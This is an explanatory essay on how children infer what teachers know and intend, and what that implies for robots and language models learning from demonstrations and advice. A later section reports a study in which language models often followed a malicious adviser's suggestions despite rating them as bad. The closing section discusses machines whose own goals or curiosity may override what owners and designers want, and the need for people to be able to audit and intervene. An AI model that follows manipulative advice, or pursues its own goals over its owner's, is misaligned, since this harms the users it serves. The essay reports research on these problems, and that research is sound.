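A child who knows what a ball is can notice when someone wrongly calls it a cup. An incomplete lesson is harder to notice because everything in it is true. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) studied how children respond to such lessons.

In one study, children aged six and seven explored a toy until they had found everything it did. One group's toy had four functions, including a wind-up mechanism, while the other group had a nearly identical toy with only the wind-up mechanism. Both groups then watched a puppet teacher show a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism. The children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher as much less helpful.

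In a second experiment, after the first lesson, the teacher showed children one of a new toy's four functions. Children explored this toy more thoroughly if the first lesson had been incomplete. A complete lesson can discourage children from exploring, but those who had received an incomplete one seem to have stopped assuming that the teacher would show them everything. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, Gweon and Schulz also found that children prefer teachers who don't spend time on what the children already know, so children don't simply want as much information as possible.

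In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) tested when this ability appears. Each child rated two teachers on a scale from 0 to 20. Both teachers demonstrated one function of a toy, but one teacher's toy had only that function, while the other's had four.

| Age, and which teacher came first | Complete teacher | Incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7, complete first | 14.75 | 7.93 |
| 6–7, incomplete first | 15.86 | 8.57 |
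| 5, complete first | 16.28 | 10.31 |
| 5, incomplete first | 14.97 | 15.88 |
| 4, complete first | 17.63 | 11.56 |
| 4, incomplete first | 16.81 | 15.00 |

The older children rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever lesson they saw first. The four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete lesson first. Practice at rating a helpful teacher was not enough, because another 18 children who first rated a teacher who named familiar objects correctly still did not rate the incomplete teacher lower. When 32 four-year-olds watched both lessons and then chose the better teacher, 23 picked the complete one. Four-year-olds can apparently recognise the better lesson when they have seen both, while six-year-olds can work out for themselves what the teacher should have shown.

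Shneidman and colleagues found that two-year-olds already explore less after a lesson. So for several years children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, but often fail to blame a teacher whose omissions would mislead a pupil.

The table leaves out 34 younger children, 22 of them aged four, who rated a teacher who called a ball a cup at least as highly as one who named things correctly. Gweon and Asaba took this as a sign that these children did not understand the scale, and including them did not change the main results. Some of the children may instead have thought the inaccurate teacher was fine.

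### Learning about the teacher and the world together

Losey and O'Malley's robot inferred a person's goal and teaching strategy together. A learner can do the same with facts about the world and the teacher's knowledge and helpfulness:

P(world, teacher | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | world, teacher) × P(world, teacher)

For the toy that squeaks, "world" might be whether it also lights up, and "teacher" is what the adult knows and how careful she is. The toy is equally likely to light up or not. The child thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the adult knows everything the toy does and, independently, a 0.75 chance that she is careful. The adult shows only the squeak.

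| The adult | Belief at first | Chance of showing only the squeak if there is a light | Belief after the child finds the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the toy and is careful | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Knows the toy and is careless | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Doesn't know about the light | 0.20 | 1 | 0.56 |

If there is a light, the overall chance of seeing only the squeak is 0.36. The child should therefore put the probability of a light at 0.36/1.36, or 0.26. A child who was sure the adult was knowledgeable and careful would put it at 0.09.

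Now the child finds the light, and the last column shows how this changes the child's belief about the adult. If the adult then shows one function of a second toy, and the child expects her to know that toy about as well as the first, the probability of a hidden function is 0.42. With the point values from the coffee-machine example, where checking loses 3 points and a discovery gains 10, the learner should look for a hidden function after the second demonstration but not after the first. Similarly, six-year-olds explored more after an incomplete lesson.

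The same calculation separates ignorance from carelessness. The probability that the adult is careful falls from 0.75 to 0.38 if the child learns that the adult had used the light herself, but stays at 0.75 if the child learns that the adult had never seen it.

Adults make this distinction too. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, showed 1,024 people cartoons of a teacher demonstrating a device that could give the time, report the weather, say hello or beep. Their model assumes that a teacher weighs the benefit to the pupil against the effort of each demonstration:

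P(demonstrations | what the teacher knows, α) ∝ exp(α × value to the pupil − cost)

An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer α, the weight the teacher gives to the pupil's learning. People rated teachers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings rose by 1.1 points for each function the teacher showed and fell by 0.3 for each one the teacher knew. Leaving out the weather function also lowered a teacher's rating more than leaving out the beep.

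People only partly excused teachers for ignorance. Among teachers who showed everything they knew, people rated those who showed two functions above those who showed one. After answering questions about a teacher's knowledge and intentions, though, they raised their ratings of a teacher who had known only one function by 0.77 points. The model, with two settings fitted to the data, explained 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the cartoon. Its task was easier than the one most learners face, because the cartoons made clear what the device did and what the teacher knew.

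### When a dataset has many demonstrators

Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that imitation learning in robotics usually assumes only one possible demonstrator. Standard methods also tend to assume that this person is good at the task. A dataset collected from many people can break both assumptions.

Mixed skill is the simpler problem. Suppose a skilled operator picks up a jug by the handle 95% of the time, trainees do so 60% of the time, and trainees recorded three-quarters of the data. A cloned policy that reproduces the frequencies in its training set will use the handle 69% of the time. If the policy also receives a label identifying the operator, it can learn the two habits separately, and engineers can then select the skilled operator's.

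Demonstrators who use different methods can be a problem even if they are all skilled. One operator might carry a cup 20 centimetres to the left of a vase and another 20 centimetres to the right. A policy that predicts one position and minimises the mean squared error will learn the average, which goes through the vase. A model that predicts several possible paths can avoid this, but it still needs a way to choose between them.

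Mixed purposes also cause errors in inverse reinforcement learning. In the sandwich example, an adult who cares about clean food wipes her hands with probability 0.88, and one who just wants to eat soon does so with probability 0.27. If each recorded half the demonstrations, wiping appears in 57% of them. A learner that assumes a single demonstrator will infer that wiping is worth 0.3 points more than going straight to the lid. The true values are 2 points more for the first adult and 1 point less for the second, so the inferred reward describes neither of them. More data from the same two people would increase the learner's confidence in this reward without correcting it.

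### Choosing people with similar goals

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested whether people choose whom to copy by inferring what others want. In their experiment, 150 adults collected coloured gems in a grid, where each colour was worth a certain number of points. Each participant first watched two computer-controlled players, one of which had the same point values as the participant.

In the next levels, 72 of the participants could see which way each player went but not where the gems were. In each of two such levels, 63 of the 72 took a path closer to that of the player who shared their preferences. When the gems were new and participants had not been told what they were worth, 50 still did so the first time and 55 the second.

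The other 78 watched two new players, one of whom made the same choices as the player they agreed with. They then had to pick among unfamiliar gems with only the new players to guide them. In the first level, 52 followed the new player who seemed to share their tastes, but in the second only 41 did, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest that some people wanted to find out what the other gem was worth. Many participants also reported choosing at random, and some may have thought one player was more skilled, although the instructions ruled this out.

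Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose that machines should also choose whom to imitate, and that they could do so from little evidence by sorting people into groups with similar goals. A household robot should adapt this proposal by looking for demonstrators whose goals resemble its owner's rather than its own, because it is trying to find out what the owner wants. The demonstrators also need to be skilled, since someone who shares the owner's taste in coffee may still make it badly.

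A robot must also decide whether watching anyone is worth the time. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) model a learner that considers what the other person might be trying to do, works out what it would learn by watching, and watches only if that takes less effort than exploring alone.

Suppose a robot needs a mug that is in one of four cupboards, and it loses 4 points for each cupboard it opens. If it searches alone, it loses 10 points on average. It could first watch someone who knows the kitchen, losing 1 point for each step it watches. If she also wants a mug, three steps would reveal the right cupboard, and the robot would lose 7 points in total, including the 4 for opening it. If she wants something else, the robot loses 3 points watching and still has to search, for an average total of 13. It should watch only if the chance that she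 wants a mug is above one half.

Ying and colleagues tested the model with a treasure hunt in which people could pay to move, or pay less to watch another player take a step. They analysed data from 206 of the 222 people they recruited. The model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they actually watched. On one map, people watched for an average of 6.05 steps when the other player's route was useful to them, but stopped after an average of 3.88 when it became clear that the player was heading for a different treasure. Two versions of the model that never inferred the other player's goal fitted the data poorly.

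The game left out much of the problem of trust. Participants knew that the other player was an expert, and that player was pursuing its own treasure and had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Whether language models judge motives

Language models learn from text by people who wanted very different things, and as agents they also receive advice while they work. Wu and colleagues tested whether they take a speaker's motives into account. Their benchmark is a model in which a speaker weighs two rewards:

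joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

In this equation, λ measures the speaker's benevolence, not noise. Suppose a coffee machine is equally likely to earn a buyer 1 point or lose her 1 point, and the speaker earns 2 points if she buys it. The speaker chooses by the usual rule for noisy choice, with the noise set at 1. A recommendation should raise the buyer's belief that the machine is good from 0.5 to 0.73 if the speaker cares only about the buyer, but only to 0.52 if λ is 0.25.

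In simple scenarios, language models did something similar. They read product recommendations from people who ranged from strangers to partners and who earned between nothing and $1,000 for recommending the product. GPT-4o's judgements of the products had a correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark's predictions, which were based on GPT-4o's own ratings of each speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. Models trained to reason at length did worse, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.33.

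The agreement nearly disappeared on 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos. Across three models and several kinds of prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The correlations measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another, so a model could score well and still trust the wrong channel.

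Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this test for teaching in *Beyond Skepticism*. They report that agreement with a rational model fell towards zero on transcripts of online language lessons, teachers' feedback and translation forums, but that a prompt tailored to teaching raised the correlations to between 0.287 and 0.345.

Those results are not reliable. All 16 correlations that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on teaching transcripts are identical, to three decimal places, to those Wu and colleagues had published for YouTube adverts. The 30 comparison figures in Chen and colleagues' test with fictional tutors also match those from the product recommendations. Tests on different material would almost never agree so exactly, so the comparison figures probably do not describe teaching. Without them, nobody can tell whether the tailored prompt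 improved anything. The paper also plots learning curves for the method, although the method only changes the prompt and involves no training. We still don't know how well language models recognise teaching intent in real lessons.

The evidence about advice is better. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks, such as finding a safe download among infected websites or spotting the best deal among online listings. Another model, which had the right answer, gave them either helpful or malicious advice.

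When asked directly, the models could tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the helpful adviser's suggestions at 0.54 on average and the malicious adviser's at −0.47. But they often followed the bad advice. The researchers tried two remedies, a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and a running estimate of how helpful the adviser was, based on the model's own ratings of each suggestion. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes the researchers report. Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks.

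| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Running estimate of the adviser | 67% | 74% |

With the running estimate, the models did about as well as they had on their own, whoever was advising them. The estimate protected them mostly by making them ignore the adviser. It starts at 0.5, and one suggestion rated at 0.54 raises it only to 0.57. The system follows its own choice unless the estimate exceeds its confidence in itself, which was around 0.7 for these models. The agent made only one decision in the shopping and coding tasks, so the estimate had little chance to rise high enough for it to follow a good adviser.

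Preschoolers in the word-learning experiments have an advantage because they hear each person name familiar objects before they have to rely on anyone. An agent could similarly test an adviser by asking a few questions whose answers it already knows. The test would be better at detecting incompetent advisers than malicious ones, because a manipulator could answer those questions correctly and lie later.

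### What to build in and what to record

The simplest and most useful part of children's selectivity for a machine to copy is keeping a record of who has been right. If the machine treats all success rates as equally likely at first, a standard estimate of an operator's success rate is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). An operator who has succeeded 18 times out of 20 scores 0.86, and one with no record scores 0.5. Engineers would have to compare attempts of similar difficulty, because the best operators may get the hardest jobs.

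After an incomplete lesson, a robot could also explore more the next time the same person teaches it, as six-year-olds do. It should estimate the teacher's knowledge and care separately, since someone who doesn't know one machine may be an excellent guide to another. Engineers have less reason to copy children's preference for adults, or infants' tendency to imitate people from their own group, because neither age nor group membership is a good measure of who knows the task.

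A machine can't decide whom to learn from if its training set has discarded the information needed to judge the demonstrators. At a minimum, the training set should mark all of one person's recordings with the same code, which need not reveal her name, and note whether each attempt succeeded. It should also record what she was asked to do, what she knew about the task and whether anyone removed her failures afterwards. For advice or reviews, it should note who was paying.

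A description such as "expert operator" is a poor substitute for a record of reliability. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) sets a similar standard for language-model agents, which should give no weight to a claim of expertise if they can't verify it and the person has no such record.

The notes on Shoba Kirubakaran's footage would show that she was working, not teaching. A code linking her recordings would let a learner see that she packs the same way every day. To tell whether that is her own habit or the factory's rule, the learner would also need recordings of her colleagues and a note of which factory they all worked in.

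## What children bring to a demonstration that machines may lack

Even with better records of who acted and why, a machine would lack much of what a child has when she watches an adult. A child who watches someone pack aprons has hands of her own and has probably worn an apron. She can also pick one up afterwards and try to fold it, with an adult nearby to help.

### A shared body and shared needs

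Children know what it is like to be hungry, to have sticky fingers or to be too short for a shelf. An adult who reaches for the peanut butter probably has a goal that the child has had too, so the child can set aside most other goals before considering the details of the action.

A short list of possible goals makes a demonstration much more informative. Suppose a demonstration is ten times as probable under the right goal as under any other. A learner who starts with four equally likely goals should give the right one a probability of 0.77 after seeing it. A learner who starts with 100 should give it only 0.09, and would need three independent demonstrations in total to reach 0.91.

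The evidence that a similar body helps children in this way is indirect. The toddlers in Meltzoff's study who did not complete a mechanical device's failed attempts may have needed to see someone like themselves, or they may not have expected a device to have goals. Similarity can also mislead children. For example, a child who hates coffee may misjudge why an adult makes it.

A learner's body also limits what it can copy. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which a tutor helped 30 children build a pyramid from blocks. None of them blindly matched the tutor's movements, and they imitated only acts they could already perform fairly well. The demonstrations helped them see what to do next more than how to move.

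A robot arm that watches human hands can't rely on such a stock of matching movements, a difficulty engineers call the correspondence problem. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) explain in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that teleoperation avoids the problem because a person supplies the robot's own motor commands. In their view, relying on teleoperation limits how many skills engineers can add and how fast and agile the robot can be. Training on video of people reduces the need for teleoperation but has not replaced it.

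A machine without a body can still have a short list of goals that a demonstrator might have. Text contains many descriptions of hungry people and dirty hands, and Rational Inverse Reasoning already uses a model trained on such text to propose what a demonstrator wants. Lacking a human body therefore probably hinders a machine more in carrying out a task than in guessing its purpose.

### Teachers who watch the learner

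The tutor in the pyramid study also responded to what each child did. According to Sigaud and colleagues, tutors in such sessions keep children interested and on task, and stop them from giving up in frustration. When a child attempts a step clumsily, the tutor may base the next demonstration on that attempt, performing a cleaner version for the child to copy.

The psychologist Jerome Bruner called such help scaffolding. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarises his account, in which the adult gradually helps less and demands more as the child improves.

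Children also adjust their teaching to what the learner already knows. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes a study with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which played music. When the learner knew nothing about the toy, children pressed all 20 buttons, because a learner who saw only the working ones might think that every button played music. When the learner already knew that only a few buttons worked, children pressed just the three that did.

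A recording of the shorter lesson would mislead a machine that had no information about whom the lesson was for, and most training data lacks that information. Gweon and colleagues note that the people who labelled some of the most influential image datasets had little idea how anyone would use the labels. Sigaud and colleagues similarly complain that human tutors who teach machines interactively usually give every learner the same demonstrations, whatever it has already learned.

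One simulation suggests that a tutor who adjusts to the learner could help a machine learn. A robot called GANGSTR practised arranging five blocks, with a program as its tutor. The tutor kept a map of the arrangements the robot had discovered. It suggested one at the edge of that map and, if the robot succeeded, another one move further on. The researchers varied the share of sessions with the tutor from none to all, and a moderate share worked best. But this tutor had an exact copy of the learner's map, which no parent or robot owner has.

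Developers also respond to a machine's mistakes. They test a model, collect more data where it is weak and retrain it. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as learning that human experts do on the machine's behalf. This help is slower and less specific than a parent's, because developers usually respond to scores over many attempts, long after any single mistake. DAgger is closer to tutoring, since the expert corrects the robot in situations the robot itself has reached.

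### Finding new uses for things

Between lessons, children play with objects and discover things nobody showed them. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that this separates children from language models. They described the models as a cultural technology, like writing or print, that passes on what people already know. In their account, innovation depends on contact with the world.

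One study used everyday objects to test whether people choose a substitute tool because it goes with the usual one or because it would do the job. In one question, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler goes with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The study included 42 children aged three to seven. The table shows how often each group made each kind of choice.

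| Group | Goes with the usual tool | Would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) disputed that conclusion. GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, which is less than the 10.5 points by which the children trailed the adults, and nobody had concluded from that larger gap that children struggle to innovate.

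Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new questions and made them harder by adding a second tempting but useless object to each. The 100 adults they tested answered about 86% correctly. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to answer at once, but reached 85% when told to evaluate each object before choosing. The gap Yiu and colleagues found had more or less closed by early 2025, at least between models and adults on multiple-choice questions.

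Models still do poorly on more demanding tests. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 household problems and asked them to choose both an object and the part of it that would help, such as the sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, the models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that such problems are also hard for models that work from images.

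The 19% may understate what the models can do. GPT-5.2 generated the object descriptions and the problems, and a language model judged which solution was best, so some answers that counted as wrong might have worked. The main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether a six-year-old would do better.

### Finding out by experiment

Children can also discover how an unfamiliar machine works by experimenting with it. Psychologists study this with a box that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of these blocks is enough, and sometimes it takes several together. Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds who explored such a box freely worked out which blocks mattered. Several language models given a written description of the children's tests did not work out the rule. Some of the models' answers referred to published papers about the box,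 so their training data evidently included the experiment.

By 2026 the best models could do the experiments themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and models four objects, two of which mattered. They called these "nexioms", a new word, to make it harder to rely on prior knowledge of the task. Each learner chose which combinations to test and when to stop. The table shows how many found both the right objects and the right rule.

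| Learner | Any one object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

When both objects were needed, GPT-5 used about 10 tests in its successful attempts and adults used about 11. GPT-5's 24 attempts at each rule covered only six arrangements, four times each, so they are weaker evidence than 24 different problems would be. But the result still shows that a language model can discover a causal rule by experiment.

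Samiei and colleagues tested no children, so their study doesn't show that GPT-5 does as well as a child. In the earlier studies they cite, preschoolers recognised more readily than adults that a box needed two blocks together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models shared the adults' bias towards rules where any one block is enough. The models' success also depends on the problem. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved every problem with one causal structure but only two-thirds of those with another, and adding pictures made most models perform worse.

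Samiei and colleagues also tested whether it matters who does the experiment. When both objects were needed, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of adults who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded, though confusion may partly explain their score. The gap between the first two groups matters for learning from demonstration because a machine trained on recordings is in the position of the adults who only watched. The recordings show actions that answered the demonstrator's questions, but the machine may need different information.

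A language model can run tests during a conversation, but in most current systems the results do not change the model. Dupoux and colleagues even say that deployed models learn essentially nothing, though they cite recent work on models that adapt while in use. A child who discovers that a teapot draws circles can still use that knowledge the next day.

### Learning with little direct teaching

Whether children need teachers depends on what counts as a teacher. Gweon and colleagues use the word for anyone whose behaviour a learner can learn from, including someone who presses a button on a toy without thinking about who might be watching. By that definition, nearly all learning from other people involves a teacher. The claim that children need people who intend to inform them is much stronger.

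The cultural differences that Thiele and colleagues pointed out make the stronger claim doubtful as a general rule. For example, Nahua children who help bake for the Day of the Dead encounter the custom by doing real work. If children can become competent members of societies where adults mostly expect them to learn by watching, lessons addressed to them can't be the only way to acquire cultural knowledge.

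This doesn't refute natural pedagogy, because infants could be ready to learn from teaching they seldom receive. The gaze-following result from Vanuatu is consistent with this. But the comparisons between societies don't measure how much deliberate teaching each child received or how well each learned without it, so they can't show how much teaching adds.

These children also don't show that recordings are enough for a machine. A child who learns beside working adults can choose where to look, join in, and see how people react when she does something wrong. A recording from a camera worn by a textile worker gives a machine none of these opportunities. Children who have few lessons may still have many chances to act, and they could learn from those chances much of what children elsewhere learn from lessons.

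### Working out a goal without adopting it

A child who watches her father make coffee can understand that he wants coffee without wanting any herself. Children also have plans of their own, so the tutors that Sigaud and colleagues describe have to persuade them to take up the task. A machine can also understand what someone wants without acting to bring it about.

The difference is visible in a standard rule for choosing actions:

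value of an action = Σ P(goal | demonstration) × U(action, goal)

The first term is the learner's belief about what the person wants, and the second term, U, is how much the learner gains from the action if the person has that goal. The sum runs over all possible goals. Watching people more carefully can improve the first term, but U has to come from another source, such as the designer or a separate part of training.

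Suppose two robots see a woman walking towards the last clean mug, and both correctly give a probability of 0.9 that she wants it. Each gains 2 points for taking the mug to a guest. The first robot also loses 10 points if it takes a mug that someone else wants, so its expected score for taking this one is 2 − (0.9 × 10) = −7, and it leaves the mug. The second robot has no such penalty, so it takes the mug, and hurries because it expects the woman to take it otherwise. Both robots would get the same score on a test of whether they know what the woman wants.

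Most of the tests of goal inference in the earlier sections measure only whether a system understands what someone wants. Rational Inverse Reasoning and the robots in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning do act on the goals they infer, but only because their designers set them up to do so. Neither shows that a system trained in another way would help once it understood the goal. Similarly, the language models that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed malicious advice even after rating it as bad.

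Adopting every goal would also be unsafe, because a household robot would then help a burglar look for valuables. Sometimes a robot should adopt only some of the goals it infers. Shoba Kirubakaran packed aprons to earn a living, and a robot trained on her recording should pack the aprons without trying to earn a wage.

To find out which goals a machine will pursue, researchers have to watch what it does when the person's goal and the machine's training favor different actions. For example, they could train a delivery robot mainly for speed, check that it can predict which parcels a customer wants handled gently, and then see whether it slows down when handling those parcels. If it predicts correctly but throws them anyway, making it better at inferring what the customer wants won't fix the problem.

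### Learning to teach from text

A machine might be able to learn how teaching works without a child's upbringing. Much of the text that language models train on comes from people trying to explain something to a reader. Gweon and colleagues note that the basic training does not explicitly account for these intentions, but they leave open whether models could still learn something about the writers' minds from the text.

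*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models consider what a learner knows when they choose what to teach. In the task, a learner moves down a network of circles, collecting points, but knows only some of the connections between the circles. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and may reveal one connection.

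In one example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second circle also connects to one worth 3. The learner would have gone there if it had known about the connection, so the teacher can infer that it didn't know. Revealing that connection raises the total to 6. Revealing a connection to a circle worth nothing would not help.

The researchers compared each model's choices with several possible strategies. The best one scores a connection x by

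value of revealing x = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K with x) − V(K)]

Here K is one set of connections that the learner might know, and V is the most points it could collect with that knowledge. The teacher uses the learner's path to judge how probable each K is, then averages the improvement over all of them. A simpler strategy is to reveal the connection whose two ends are worth the most points, without considering the learner.

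The strategy that infers what the learner lacks best explained most models' choices. People were more divided, as some apparently reasoned about the learner and others used simpler rules. Most models also scored close to the best possible teacher, and most tended to do worse on the networks that people found hard.

In a second experiment, before choosing what to teach, some models had to name three connections that the learner probably didn't know. This exercise had improved people's teaching, and the benefit lasted after it ended. The models did the exercise sensibly, but it did not reliably improve their later choices and sometimes made them worse. Many were already teaching well and had little room to improve. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to think about the student first may not make it a better tutor.

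The good fit doesn't prove that the models represent what a learner knows. In the example above, the simple strategy and the best strategy pick the same connection, because that connection's ends are worth 1 and 3. The researchers therefore tested the models on networks where the simple strategy gives bad advice, and the best strategy still fitted better. Even so, Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut for turning paths and points into good advice.

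Yiu and colleagues' reasoning implies that if a system trained on human text can do something, people may be able to pass on that ability through text alone. Choosing helpful examples may be such an ability, although some of the models in the experiment had further training after learning from text. But the experiment tested the models only as teachers. A model that teaches well might still misread a human demonstration, especially when the person teaches less carefully than the model would.

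### Three proposals for what to build

Researchers who want machines to learn more as children do disagree about what is missing.

| Proposal | What the machine should do | Where its goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gweon and colleagues | Work out what the people behind its data knew and intended | Mainly from people, by inference |
| Sigaud and colleagues | Explore by itself, with help from a tutor | From the machine, under a tutor's influence |
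| Dupoux and colleagues | Switch by itself between watching and acting | From rewards and built-in signals such as curiosity |

Gweon and colleagues describe a robot that starts vacuuming while its owner is trying to nap. When he shouts "don't do that again!", it should infer that he wants quiet, and finish the job when he is awake or out. They call for datasets that vary in who was acting, for whom and why. This is the easiest of the three proposals to start, because developers could record such facts now. Its weakness is that a machine's inferences about people depend on how accurate its model of them is, as the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's experiment showed.

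Sigaud and colleagues take guided play as their model, in which a child explores and an adult steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They surveyed existing systems and found that those that set their own goals lacked most of children's social abilities, while those that reasoned about a teacher explored little on their own. The GANGSTR result supports combining exploration with guidance, though only for simulated blocks.

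The proposal from Dupoux and colleagues is the most ambitious. One part of their machine would learn by watching and another by acting, and a fixed controller would decide when to use each. A computer would develop the controller by simulating whole lifetimes of learning, scoring each one and gradually improving the starting design, as evolution does. Each lifetime provides only one score, so the method might need millions of lifetimes. If one took an hour to simulate, a million would take 114 years of computer time. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint, report no experiments with it and expect fully autonomous learners to be decades away.

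They also write that current systems cannot learn socially or judge the sources of their data. Within a conversation, models can tell good advisers from bad ones and choose what a learner needs to see, so the claim is too strong there. It describes training more fairly, since people usually select the sources beforehand.

The proposals also differ in how much control they leave to people. GANGSTR immediately pursues any goal its tutor suggests. Sigaud and colleagues would prefer a machine that weighs such suggestions against its own goals, and they accept that some machines would then be more teachable than others, as is true of children. Such a robot could do something else even if its owner explained a task perfectly.

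Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that giving a machine more freedom to learn makes it harder to guarantee what it will pursue. Signals such as curiosity can lead it away from what its designers wanted, much as animals can become addicted to things that harm them. They suggest that people should be able to audit the controller and intervene in it. The machine that Gweon and colleagues describe may not need goals of its own in this sense, but even after working out that its owner was tired, it would still need a reason to let him sleep.
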